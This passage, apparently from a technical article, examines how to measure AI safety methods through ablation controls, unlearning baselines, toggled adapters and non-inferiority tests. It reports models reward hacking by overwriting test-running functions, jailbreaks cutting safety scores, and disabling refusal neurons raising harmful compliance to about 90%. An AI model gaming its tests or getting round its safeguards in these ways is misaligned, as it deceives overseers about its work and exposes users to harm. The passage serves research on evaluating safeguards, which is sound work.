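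Other behaviours depend on more specific parts. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Disabling five selected heads in Llama-3.1-8B cut its score on school maths problems by about 41%, compared with 6% for five random heads. In *Perturbation Probing* (2026), disabling 50 selected neurons in Qwen3-4B reduced the gap between the model's scores for refusing and for complying by 64%, while disabling 50 random neurons changed it by less than 1%. But only 3 of 520 responses became harmful, and all three contained disclaimers. A large change inside a model can have very little effect on what users see, so a toggle test should count how many outputs change.

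"The same size" also needs a definition, because disabling a random part that is usually inactive would have little effect and make the comparison too easy. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) therefore uses random features whose activation statistics match those of the selected ones. The study measures how often Llama-3.3-70B corrects itself while a steering vector is pushing it off course. Disabling 26 features linked to self-correction lowered the rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while disabling matched random features raised it slightly, to 4.2%. A vision study, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), goes further and replaces the ablation with a disturbance that has the same size and location but is unrelated to what the block had computed.

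One random draw may be unrepresentative. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared five selected heads in GPT-2 small with 1,000 random draws, using test data not used to select them. Disabling the selected heads had a much larger effect. Huang also found that a common way of disabling heads acts at the wrong point in the calculation. The top five heads under this method and the top five under the corrected method did not overlap. Developers should check that a toggle disables the part they think it does.

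The unprepared-toggle control is the closest equivalent of a random part for a removable adapter, because its spare adapter matches the real one in size and position. Removing an untrained adapter would be a much weaker control because it would barely change the model.

### Other parts can compensate

Disabling a component can also have less effect than expected. Researchers have repeatedly found that when they disable an important component, later ones partly restore the output, an effect called self-repair.

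Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of it isn't repair at all. In their account, some components oppose the important one all the time, in proportion to its signal, and disabling it simply ends the opposition. They tested this on true-or-false questions in four models by setting the important component's signal to a chosen level λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at 0 it is absent, and at −1 it is reversed. Each later component's contribution to the right answer then followed a straight line:

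contribution = own effect + γλ

A component with a negative γ is a counterweight. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to λ, and 52 of those were counterweights. That proportion may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers picked components associated with words for truth and falsity.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a component pushes a model towards hacking with strength 10λ and a counterweight pushes back with strength 4λ. In normal operation, λ = 1 and the net push is 6. Setting λ to 0 removes both, so the measured effect is 6 even though the component contributed 10.

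The on/off contrast correctly measures the toggle's effect as 6, because users get the net effect, compensation included. That figure would be wrong only as an estimate of how much of the hacking the component caused. A developer who planned to remove or retrain the counterweight later would need to know how the two quantities differ.

How much a model's remaining parts compensate can change as more parts are removed. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten attention heads, one at a time, from the small model Pythia-410M. The backup heads responded more strongly with each removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) presents a way to find such backups by testing each head again after disabling the main ones. Switching half of a safety measure on or off may therefore have much less or much more than half the effect of switching all of it.

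Finding a part whose removal eliminates a behaviour also doesn't prove that the behaviour is located only there. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) searched three models for small sets of neurons that could produce refusals by themselves. Disabling one such set, less than 1% of the model, raised the success rate of harmful requests from 33–48% to about 90%, far more than disabling a random set of the same size. But when they repeated the search on one model, the sets they found overlapped by only 26%.

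### What should replace the missing part?

Disabling part of a model means replacing that part's output with another value. Zero is the simplest choice, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that it is arbitrary, since the model's parts may never output zero in normal use. Researchers also use the part's average output, or its output on a different input, which they call resampling.

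In the invented example, a replacement that set λ to −0.5 instead of 0 would change the net push from 6 to −3. The measured effect of the same part of the same model would then be 9 instead of 6. Ahmad and colleagues found that zero and average replacement set λ to different values, and that these values vary from prompt to prompt.

The choice of replacement for a disabled part's output can decide the result. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests whether a small part of a model can reproduce its predictions when everything else is disabled. It did so in 33% of cases when the other outputs were replaced with zero, but in only 3% when they were resampled. The higher figure is misleading because using zero also removed the parts that opposed the prediction. In other cases the choice hardly matters. For the five maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B, replacing their outputs with zero cut the score by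 41%, and replacing them with their average cut it by 36%. The grammar study suggests that the two methods give similar results when the average output is close to zero. This was true in most of its models, and the results there were almost identical. The methods agreed much less in GPT-2, where many averages were far from zero.

GRAFT's adapters largely avoid this problem because their output is zero when training begins. Setting FORGET to zero therefore restores a state the network has been in, although RETAIN has changed since then. A module that has been part of the network from the start, as in GRAM, has no natural value to switch it off to. However, Ward and colleagues note that GRAM, like GRAFT with anchoring, trains the model partly in the form that developers will deploy.

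### What a 63% reduction is relative to

GRAFT needs a monitor to flag at least some hacks. Ward and colleagues mention a concurrent blog post whose author tried to do without a monitor by using a steering vector to decide what each of two adapters would learn. That experiment is a good test of the condition because its headline result is a roughly 63% reduction in hacking.

The experimenter trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems in which the model could cheat by overwriting the function that runs the tests. The experimenter derived a direction for hacking from pairs of invented solutions, one honest and one cheating, and used it with opposite signs to set the starting values of two halves of an adapter. The experimenter hoped that the half already pointing towards hacking would learn most of the hacking. After 30 training steps, the toggle reset that half to its starting values. Setting it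 to zero would have been a poor substitute, because the starting values came partly from the model's original weights.

On held-out problems, the model hacked 52.9% of the time with the hacking half of the adapter active and 19.5% of the time after the reset. This on/off comparison shows a reduction of (52.9 − 19.5) / 52.9 = 63% relative to the same model with the hacking half active. It supports the claim that most of the hacking in that run depended on what that half had learned.

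The comparison doesn't show that users would get 63% less hacking than from an ordinarily trained model. The experimenter had set up one half of the adapter to make hacking easy to learn, which could well make Y(1,0) higher than Y(0,0). If ordinary training for 30 steps produced a hack rate of 40%, the reduction would be about half, and if it produced 20%, there would be almost no reduction. The experimenter also trained adapters with other starting values and deployed them whole, which is closer to ordinary training. But those runs lasted 40 steps rather than 30, and hacking in this environment can increase quickly. In the environment's original version, which used larger batches, the same model was hacking 79% of the time after 80 to 100 steps.

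In a control with the signs reversed, the deployed model hacked 22% of the time, only 2.5 points more than with the correct signs. That difference is less than one of the 32 test problems. The experimenter thinks the sign had some effect, partly because the reversed model also solved slightly fewer problems (15% against 17%). It seems at least as likely that most of the drop in hacking came from resetting half the adapter, which undoes much of what the model learned in training, whatever direction that half started from.

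An earlier version of the experiment shows that a separate ordinary-training run isn't always enough either. In that version, the steering vector was used to choose which attempts updated which adapter. Ordinary training led to hacking on 32.3% of problems, and the new method reduced this to zero, but so did using a vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves. To save time, the experimenter had added hacking examples written by another model, and these were so unlike the model's own attempts that almost any meaningful direction could pick them out. The 32-point reduction was real in that setting, but it didn't depend on using a direction for hacking.

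### Ordinary prompts and attacks

A perfect off state can't make up for poorly chosen test prompts. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé studied steering methods that reduce over-refusal, cautious models' tendency to reject harmless requests such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The question is whether this steering, which isn't itself a safety measure, damages safety. The models stay frozen, so comparing them with steering on and off gives exactly the effect of adopting it.

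Most of the methods did little damage on plain harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé then put jailbreak text in front of 100 harmful requests, using 25 different jailbreaks written to get past a model's safeguards. The table gives safety scores for the simplest method, which steers along the difference between average activations. A score of 1 is completely safe.

| Model | Plain requests: off | Plain requests: on | With jailbreaks: off | With jailbreaks: on |
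|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Steering seems to make Gemma-2-2B slightly safer on plain requests but makes it clearly less safe under attack, so even the direction of the effect depends on the prompts. The researchers designed this version of the method to preserve refusals of harmful requests, but it still failed. Their explanation is that jailbreak text makes the activations for a harmful request look like those for a harmless one, so a vector that increases answers to harmless requests also increases answers to disguised harmful ones.

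HyperSafe also relies on activations, and the benchmarks behind its 23-point contrast consist mainly of direct requests, so some jailbreaks might get past it. Aliev and colleagues could test this by rerunning the on/off comparison with jailbreaks. They wouldn't need to train another model for a valid comparison, because switching HyperSafe off leaves just the fine-tuned model on every prompt, including jailbreaks.

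## What should a model trained without the method be?

If a model with its toggle off doesn't behave like an ordinarily trained one, the developer has to train a second model for comparison. For methods that control access to a skill, a model trained without the method can be one of two kinds. An ordinarily trained model learns from all the data, including the hazardous text, without the safety method. A filtered model learns only from what remains after data filtering, in which the developer removes the hazardous text.

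Suppose a developer tests three models on difficult virology questions. A model trained in the ordinary way answers 60% correctly, the deployed model (with its virology module removed) answers 25%, and a filtered model, which never read the virology papers, answers 20%. The with/without contrast is 60 − 25 = 35 points, which is the gain over ordinary practice. The deployed model scores only 25 − 20 = 5 points above the filtered model, so a better removal method could improve little on this result. If the filtered model had scored 3%, the gain would still be 35 points, but the deployed model would have retained 22 points of virology skill.

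With Y(filtered) as the filtered model's rate, the two comparisons are related by

Y(0,0) − Y(1,1) = [Y(0,0) − Y(filtered)] − [Y(1,1) − Y(filtered)]

The first bracket is the effect filtering would have, here 40 points, and the second is how far the deployed model falls short of that, here 5 points. For reward hacking, the equivalent of a filtered model is one trained on data without the hacks, like the clean-data model that Riché and colleagues used as a reference.

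A filtered model rarely scores zero, because it can infer some of the missing material from what it did read. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, measured this on Wikipedia. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on about 6 million articles and gave each article its own pattern of extra neurons, which tend to absorb facts found only there. To make the model forget an article, they replaced its pattern with that of the most similar article. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than plausible wrong ones. After the switch, the model still knew some facts that appeared only in the forgotten article. A model retrained without the article knew those facts too, so they weren't evidence that removal had failed. On facts that the retrained model didn't know, switching patterns sharply reduced the model's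 knowledge. Neither an on/off test nor a comparison with an ordinarily trained model could have distinguished the facts the retrained model knew from those it didn't.

### One training run in place of five

GRAM, the method of Roland and colleagues, aims to give a developer several filtered models for the price of one training run. In each layer, the small modules for sensitive fields sit beside a large core block that always runs. The layer's output is

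*h*(out) = core(*h*(in)) + Σ *m*(*i*) × module *i*(*h*(in))

where *m*(*i*) is 1 if module *i* is running and 0 if it isn't. Training treats sensitive and general text differently:

- On text from a sensitive field, the core and that field's module run together. The module always learns, and the rest of the network does so with a probability of 0.3 or 0.5 in the main experiments.
- On general text, the core always learns. With a probability of 0.5 or 0.2, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core performs well whether or not a module is attached.

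The ordinary-training model, which Roland and colleagues call the baseline, learns from the same data without modules. For data filtering they trained five models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one sensitive field. They also tested four cheaper alternatives:

- FT-LoRA trains a base model on general text, freezes it, and then trains a removable adapter for each field.
- FT-Full does the same but trains a complete copy of the model for each field.
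- MaxEnt takes the finished baseline and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the hazardous text.
- DEMix gives every field a separate block of equal size, with no shared core block.

### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure skill by how well a model predicts text from a field. The measure is the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next words a higher probability. Differences in loss are hard to interpret because each further reduction takes more training than the last. They therefore convert losses into amounts of training in three steps:

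1. Record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit the curve *L*(*s*) = *A*(*s* + *s*₀)^(−α), where *s* is the number of training steps.
2. For any other model with loss ℓ, find the step at which the baseline had that loss, which is *s* = (*A*/ℓ)^(1/α) − *s*₀.
3. Divide by the same figure for the baseline's own final loss. The result is the compute ratio.

In an invented example with *A* = 10, α = 0.1 and *s*₀ = 0, a baseline trained for 100,000 steps has a final loss of 10 × 100,000^(−0.1) = 3.16. If the loss with the virology module removed is 3.39, the baseline reached that loss after (10/3.39)^10, or about 50,000, steps, so the compute ratio is 0.5. A second increase of the same size, to 3.62, would lower the ratio only to 0.26.

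The baseline's compute ratio is 1 by definition, so the difference in compute ratio with and without the method is 1 minus the deployed model's ratio.

### Results on children's stories

The first experiment used 2 million short children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, stood in for sensitive fields. The models had 26 million parameters, and each method was run with three random seeds.

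| Method | General topics | Retained topics | Forgotten topics | Forgotten topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| FT-LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| FT-Full | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM's averages nearly match filtering's in every column, but individual topics vary more. For instance, when the models kept alien encounters and forgot deadlines, the compute ratio for deadline stories was 0.61 with GRAM and 0.65 with filtering.

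Filtering achieves a with/without contrast of only 0.22, so GRAM's contrast of 1 − 0.77 = 0.23 is not as weak as it looks. A filtered model that has never read a story about aliens still predicts one as well as the baseline did after 78% of its training, presumably because most of what it needs is in other children's stories. GRAM's tiny advantage in forgetting probably means nothing, because its feed-forward blocks are 9% narrower than the filtered model's once all its modules are removed, and it may just be a slightly weaker model. DEMix has the lowest score on the forgotten topics only because it learned very little of anything, so scores on those topics can be misleading on their own.

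How closely GRAM matches filtering also depends on its settings. When the core learned from every sensitive story, the scores were 0.89 on the forgotten topics and 0.97 on general topics. When it learned from none of them, they fell to 0.69 and 0.90. A developer can tune GRAM to reach almost any level of forgetting, so its match with filtering on the forgotten topics is impressive only because its scores on general and retained topics also match at the same setting.

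### Hazardous fields and larger models

The second experiment used 800-million-parameter models and realistic data, with 16 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of general text and about 40 million each from virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The general text included ordinary scientific papers prepared in the same way as the sensitive ones. Without them, a model trained on virology papers might have predicted such papers better only because it had learned how papers are laid out.

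GRAM and FT-LoRA again gave results close to those of filtering on general, retained and forgotten text. FT-LoRA's scores generally dropped when its adapters were combined to switch several fields back on, while GRAM's virology score stayed the same with all four modules running.

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion. The compute ratio on forgotten fields fell as the models grew, for filtering as well as for GRAM and FT-LoRA. The researchers suggest that a small baseline gains mostly general knowledge of language, which a filtered model gains too, while a large baseline also learns specifics found only in the hazardous text. The trend is less certain for the two largest sizes because they had one run each.

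In their summary of the work, Roland and colleagues caution that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the forgotten skills, such as virology, even as the compute ratio falls. They lag further behind their own baselines because those baselines have improved even more. A developer who wants to claim that a model can't help someone make a weapon therefore needs an absolute test of that skill as well as a comparison with ordinary training.

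### Can an attacker train the skill back in?

Someone with access to a model's parameters can fine-tune it on hazardous text. If the method only suppressed the skill, a little training may bring it back. But any model gets better at virology when it trains on virology papers. Fine-tuning the filtered model on the same text shows how much of the improvement is new learning.

In the stories experiment, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 text samples per forgotten topic. The compute ratio rose by 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, which suggests GRAM had little hidden knowledge to recover. MaxEnt's rose by 0.14, to almost the baseline's level. The attack on the hazardous fields used about half a million tokens per field, or 1.3% of the field's training text, and gave the same ranking. An attacker with much more text could partly restore the skill even in a filtered model.

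### Selective Gradient Masking and the choice of filter

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) compares a related method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), with two filtered models. SGTM reserves a small part of each layer for the hazardous subject. Text labelled hazardous updates only that part. Some text labelled safe trains the network with the reserved part set to zero, which prepares the network to work without that part. All other text trains the whole network normally. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved part to zero.

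The main experiment used 254-million-parameter models trained on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for a hazardous subject. An automatic classifier gave each article one topic label, but an article labelled as medicine or chemistry may also contain biology. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine and health, chemistry, or earth and environment.

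Shilov and colleagues also converted losses into training compute, but they fitted their curves through the final losses of four ordinary models of different sizes. The table restates their results as compute ratios, where ordinary training is 1. Because the curves differ, these figures aren't directly comparable with those for GRAM.

| Model | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
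| Weak filter | 0.05 | 0.93 | 1.10 |
| Strict filter | 0.04 | 0.33 | 1.15 |
| SGTM, reserved part removed | 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.95 |

SGTM keeps nearly twice as much knowledge of related subjects as the strict filter does, but a third less than the weak filter. The weak filter left in the biology in medical articles, and the strict filter removed a great deal that wasn't biology, so neither produced exactly "a model that never learned biology". Anyone who claims that a method matches filtering should therefore specify the filter.

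To test recovery, they fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the ordinary model. This took 350 steps each for SGTM and the strict filter, 325 for the weak filter, and only 50 for RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of the hazardous subject.

However, SGTM's model was slightly worse at general knowledge, and a worse model might relearn anything more slowly. To check this, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general loss matched SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM's model took about as long to relearn biology as the weak-filter model, and it relearned more slowly than the strict-filter model only for roughly the first 100 steps. It also regained biology knowledge faster than the weak-filter model at first, so some of the removal was probably superficial.

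They also tested the model with the reserved part still attached, which is the off state. In the main version, that model had learned very little biology. A version with looser masking, which let biology text update more of the network, learned much more. The results change the picture given by an on/off test:

| Method | Toggle off | Toggle on | On/off contrast | With/without contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
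| GRAM, story topics | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| SGTM, full masking | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.99 |
| SGTM, looser masking | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.88 |

(The first row uses unrounded figures.) A developer who ran only the on/off test would prefer looser masking by a wide margin, although it leaves twelve times as much biology in the deployed model on this scale. The looser version could still be the better product for a company that wants to offer the full model to biologists, since the main version contains little biology.

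### When the labels are incomplete

A filtered model trains without the text that someone has labelled as hazardous. If the labels miss half of the hazardous text, the model still trains on that half and learns the hazardous skill. It is then no longer a gold standard for removal, and another method can remove more of the skill than filtering does.

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, reported this with Expand, Route, Ablate, the forerunner of GRAM and SGTM. They wanted a small model to forget stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland, so they added neurons to it, routed what it learned from those stories to the new neurons, then deleted them after training. With complete labels, the model trained on filtered data was the hardest to retrain. With incomplete labels, Expand, Route, Ablate removed more than filtering did, but the model also got worse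 at other stories.

Cloud and colleagues call their explanation absorption. Training on the labelled stories creates useful features in the added neurons, and those features also help the model predict similar stories that have no label. This reduces the prediction errors on the unlabelled stories, so there is less training pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

The measure of removal differs between methods. For Expand, Route, Ablate, it is the change in loss from deleting the added neurons, an on/off contrast within one model. For filtering, it is the difference in loss between two separately trained models. If the added neurons had learned unusually much or little, the ranking of the methods could have changed for reasons unrelated to the model users get.

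The GRAM experiment avoids this problem by measuring every method against the same baseline. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the training text of a 400-million-parameter model. Filtering and FT-LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran and updated all its modules on it. The compute ratio on forgotten fields was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and FT-LoRA, so the deployed model's shortfall from filtering in the equation above is −0.25. GRAM's general score was slightly lower than filtering's, at 0.96 against 0.99.

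Shilov and colleagues measured how much unlabelled material still contributes to the deployed model's abilities. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the ability in Spanish. When a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label, SGTM's deployed model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. That is a leak of 0.7%, compared with 100% for filtering, which leaves all the unlabelled Spanish in the training data. SGTM removed more of the ability in Spanish than filtering did at every rate of missing labels they tried, but filtered models were generally better at English.

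In the GRAM and Spanish tests, the missing labels were a random sample. A real classifier may miss one kind of hazardous text every time, and a module never trained on that kind may not absorb it. The Wikipedia experiment is somewhat reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier. But Roland and colleagues leave non-random errors as an open question, and GRAFT has to handle such errors because its monitors have systematic blind spots, as Ward and colleagues point out.

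Better filtering can also make a filtered model a usable standard for comparison again. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Removing whole documents made the largest model about 30 times less efficient at learning medicine than ordinary training did. Removing individual medical tokens made it more than 7,000 times less efficient. Filtering could still work well with a poor classifier if they trained with enough compute and lowered the classifier's threshold, which removed more medical text but also more harmless text. A developer who needs a filtered model only for comparison can accept that loss of harmless text. But if the filter removes too many related subjects, the model can no longer infer what a person who had read only harmless material on those subjects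 could, so it becomes too strict a standard.

### What the comparison model should share

A comparison model should match the deployed one in everything except the method, including how often each kind of text appears in the training data. In the hazardous-fields experiment, GRAM sampled sensitive text at three or four times its natural share, which helps the skills the model retains. Filtering removes text, which leaves a gap in the training budget. Shilov and colleagues filled that gap with more of the remaining articles, which is why their filtered models score above 1 on general knowledge.

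Roland and colleagues estimate compute by multiplying the number of tokens by the number of parameters that process them. If a tenth of the tokens pass through 850 million parameters instead of 800 million, total compute rises by 0.6%, and they shorten training to compensate. They make no such adjustment for filtering, where each of the five models gets a full training run. That is reasonable for a standard of comparison, but a developer with the budget for only one run would have to split it five ways, and the filtered models would be worse.

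The number of parameters can be matched in more than one way. In the stories experiment, the core and one module together were as wide as the baseline's block, while in the larger experiment the core alone was that wide and the modules added to that width.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Roland and colleagues chose the learning rate and batch size by tuning ordinary models, then used the same values for GRAM, which if anything favours the baseline. But they also resized GRAM's blocks for the test with missing labels, because GRAM needed this to perform well. A filter has fewer settings to adjust, so it may not benefit as much from the same tuning effort.

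How batches are grouped during training can largely determine the result. Developers often split the data for one update into small batches and add up the gradients. The baseline mixed general and sensitive batches within each update, but most GRAM runs below 5 billion parameters did not. To test whether this mattered, Roland and colleagues trained 200-million-parameter models both ways, with one run each. With mixed updates, the baseline scored 1.00 on sensitive fields and GRAM scored 0.69 on forgotten fields. Without mixing, the scores were 0.76 and 0.70.

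| Batches within an update | Ordinary training | GRAM, modules removed | With/without contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models mix them | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Neither model mixes them | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.06 |
| Only the ordinary model mixes them | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

These contrasts are rough because the two scores may average over different fields. Still, the mismatched comparison in the last row gives almost the same result as the fair one in the first row, even though most of its 0.30 comes from the difference in batches. The on/off contrast also changed, from 0.05 without mixing to 0.42 with it, because GRAM's modules learned far more when the batches were mixed.

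### When a second training run costs too much

All these comparisons use models far smaller than the largest commercial ones. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, says training two frontier models is prohibitively expensive. It has not used GRAM in any of its production models. A developer that can't afford to train a second model without the method has to estimate how that model would have behaved.

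The simplest substitute is a pair of smaller models, one trained with the method and one without. This assumes that the contrast between them is about the same at full size. The GRAM results suggest that it may grow with size, in which case a small pair would understate it. The contrast can also reverse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filters for text quality can help small models yet do worse than no filter when compute is plentiful, though those filters aim to improve general performance rather than remove a hazard.

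Training pairs of models at several sizes gives a trend to extrapolate, assuming that the trend continues and that nothing else in the training changes along the way. Roland and colleagues covered a hundredfold range of sizes, so a prediction for a 500-billion-parameter model would extend the trend by another hundredfold. Their largest run, at 5 billion parameters, shows the risk of reading too much into one point. At that size they began mixing GRAM's batches without reducing its extra share of sensitive text, and the score for retained virology jumped above the trend.

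A developer can also use small ordinary models to predict the loss of a full-sized one and compare the deployed model with that prediction. Small errors in the prediction matter because converting loss to a compute ratio magnifies them. With α = 0.1, as in the invented example, a 1% error in the predicted loss changes the ratio by about 10%. An error of that size doesn't matter if the deployed model's ratio is 0.01, but it would hide a 5% drop in general skill.

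An earlier model from the same company is the cheapest substitute. It resembles what medical researchers call an external control, a group of patients from outside the trial. Such a group is useful only if, apart from the treatment, it doesn't differ from the trial's patients in anything that affects the outcome. Successive models usually differ in size, data and training. Suppose last year's model answers 30% of hazardous questions and this year's, which uses the safety method, answers 25%, an apparent gain of 5 points. If the new model would have answered 50% without the method, the true gain is 25 points. But if the company bought cleaner data this year, the new model might have answered only 26% without the method, and the true gain would be 1 point.

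A developer can sometimes avoid the extra run for the filtered model by choosing a different method. FT-LoRA trains a base model only on general text and adds the sensitive skills afterwards in adapters. Without its adapters, the deployed model is the filtered model, so there is no gap between them to estimate. It will still have learned from any hazardous text that the labels missed. The developer would need another run, or one of the substitutes, only to measure how much safer the model is than one trained on everything.

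## When is the starting model the right baseline?

Every developer already has the starting model, so the baseline contrast needs no extra training run. It shows whether training has made the model more harmful. A company that has offered a model to the public for a year and accepted its risks will mainly want to know whether the next version is worse.

In medicine, comparing patients with their own condition before treatment is a weak design. The FDA's guidance on control groups describes such studies as having no internal control, because patients may get better or worse without treatment. A frozen model doesn't change by itself, so this objection mostly doesn't apply. If the developer gives the starting and final models the same test, the difference between them is the effect of everything the developer did in between. That includes both ordinary task training and the safety method, and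 this comparison can't separate their effects.

Whether the starting model is the right baseline also depends on which model counts as the start. In the Countdown-Code experiment, Ward and colleagues first gave the public version of Qwen3-8B a round of supervised fine-tuning so that it would discover hacks more consistently during reinforcement learning. The fine-tuned model, which hacked on 4.7% of puzzles, is a sensible baseline for comparing training methods. But a company that wanted to know whether its whole training process had made the model worse would need to compare the final model with the public version. If the public version hacked on, say, 1% of puzzles, GRAFT's final rate of 1.6% would be a slight deterioration instead of a 3-point improvement.

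### Training that teaches nothing also passes

If a developer sets the learning rate to zero, training changes nothing and the baseline contrast is exactly 0. Riché and colleagues point out that this would trivially prevent a model from becoming misaligned, but nobody would use it. The anchor-only model in the Countdown-Code experiment is a less extreme case. Training on clean LeetCode problems did not teach it to hack the puzzles, but made it only slightly better at solving them. GRAFT's deployed model also avoided hacking, and it solved far more puzzles than the starting model. A developer who compared the two models only on hacking would have little reason to prefer GRAFT.

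Riché and colleagues therefore measure a wanted and an unwanted trait together. In one of their nine setups, they train a model on reckless advice about extreme sports, translated into French. The wanted trait is answering in French, and the unwanted one is emergent misalignment, a broad tendency to misbehave that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. They plot both traits for each method, for the untrained model, and for models trained on clean and harmful versions of the data. A good method should be close to the clean-data model, which has learned to answer in French without becoming misaligned.

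Across the nine setups, methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more strongly generally kept less of the wanted one. A developer who looked only at the unwanted trait would have missed this trade-off. The plain inoculation adapter suppressed the unwanted trait strongly but kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting did. A version that learned when to turn the adapter down kept about as much of the wanted trait as preventative steering and suppressed the unwanted one more strongly. The confidence intervals were wide, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

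The same trade-off can occur without any training. *FIGS* (2026) tests four models for sycophancy and for failing to give people validation they deserve. The toggle is a system prompt, an instruction the model reads before the conversation, so the on/off and baseline contrasts are the same. One prompt, which the researchers adjusted by hand to do well on both measures, cut Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate from 64.4% to 24.9% without increasing failures of validation. A stricter prompt that emphasised facts reduced sycophancy by another 17.5 points but increased failures of validation by 40.9 points. The stricter prompt gave the lowest sycophancy rate for all four models, so a developer who measured only sycophancy would have chosen it for each of them.

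### How large an increase can the test rule out?

A developer who finds no significant increase in harm may simply have run too small a test. With 20 prompts per model, even a large increase could easily go unnoticed. Non-inferiority testing avoids this by requiring the developer to rule out an increase of a stated size. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) explains the method in EMA's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), which is still a draft. Adapted to a model, it has three steps:

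1. Before testing, choose a margin Δ, the smallest increase in harm that would be unacceptable.
2. Estimate the increase, Y(1,1) − Y(start), which is the baseline contrast with its sign reversed, and calculate a 95% confidence interval.
3. If the whole interval lies below Δ, the deployed model is non-inferior.

An equivalence test suits a claim that training left a behaviour unchanged, because the interval must lie between −Δ and Δ. If the claim is only that training did not make the behaviour worse, a non-inferiority test is enough.

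GRAFT's HumanEval result can serve as an example. The deployed model hacked on 1.2% of attempts and the starting model on 1.4%, so the estimated increase is −0.2 percentage points. The deployed rate had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across eight seeds, which gives a standard error of 0.5/√8 = 0.18. The starting rate comes from a single evaluation with 164 × 8 = 1,312 attempts. If those attempts were independent, its standard error would be √(0.014 × 0.986/1,312), or 0.32 points. The combined standard error is √(0.18² + 0.32²) = 0.37, and the 95% interval is

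−0.2 ± 1.96 × 0.37 = −0.9 to 0.5

The deployed model passes both tests with a margin of one point and fails both with a margin of half a point. At half a point, it narrowly fails the non-inferiority test, because the upper limit is 0.52 before rounding, but clearly fails the equivalence test, because the lower limit of −0.9 is far below −0.5.

The true interval is probably wider, because a model that hacks one attempt at a problem is more likely to hack the next. In the worst case, eight attempts at a problem would provide no more information than one. The starting rate's standard error would then be 0.92 points and the upper limit would be 1.6, so the model would fail with a one-point margin too. Most of the uncertainty comes from the starting model, so the developer can reduce it by testing that model on more problems, without training anything.

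The choice of margin matters as much as the calculation. For safety comparisons, EMA wants the margin to reflect an acceptable increase in risk, and it warns against choosing an arbitrary one just because a trial of feasible size could meet it. It also strongly discourages setting or changing a margin after seeing the data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found two conditions equivalent within a margin of 5 points, but the effect to be ruled out was itself 5 points or more. As the paper acknowledges, an effect right at that threshold was still possible.

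Developers can test usefulness in the same way. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer some answers over others and compared it with the checkpoint from before this training. Yuan set an equivalence margin of ±5 points in advance, trained eight seeds, and used three 160-item tasks based on company filings. The test used 90% intervals, which allow a 5% chance of wrongly declaring equivalence, compared with 2.5% for the EMA's 95% intervals.

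| Task | Change in accuracy (points) | Equivalent within ±5 points? |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the company, section and date | −0.55 | Yes |
| Write a structured request to a software tool | −3.52 | No |
| Assign the query to one of five categories | −30 | No |

The second task failed even though its estimated loss was under 5 points, because one of the two intervals Yuan required extended beyond the margin. The three results also show why a developer should test several skills separately, since the average loss of about 11 points describes none of the tasks well.

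Scoring can also create a false difference. Partway through training, the model's average accuracy on the extraction task seemed to fall to 61.6% because the model had begun to write section names differently, such as "1" for "Item 1", and the scoring program required an exact match. When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%.

### Equivalence within three points

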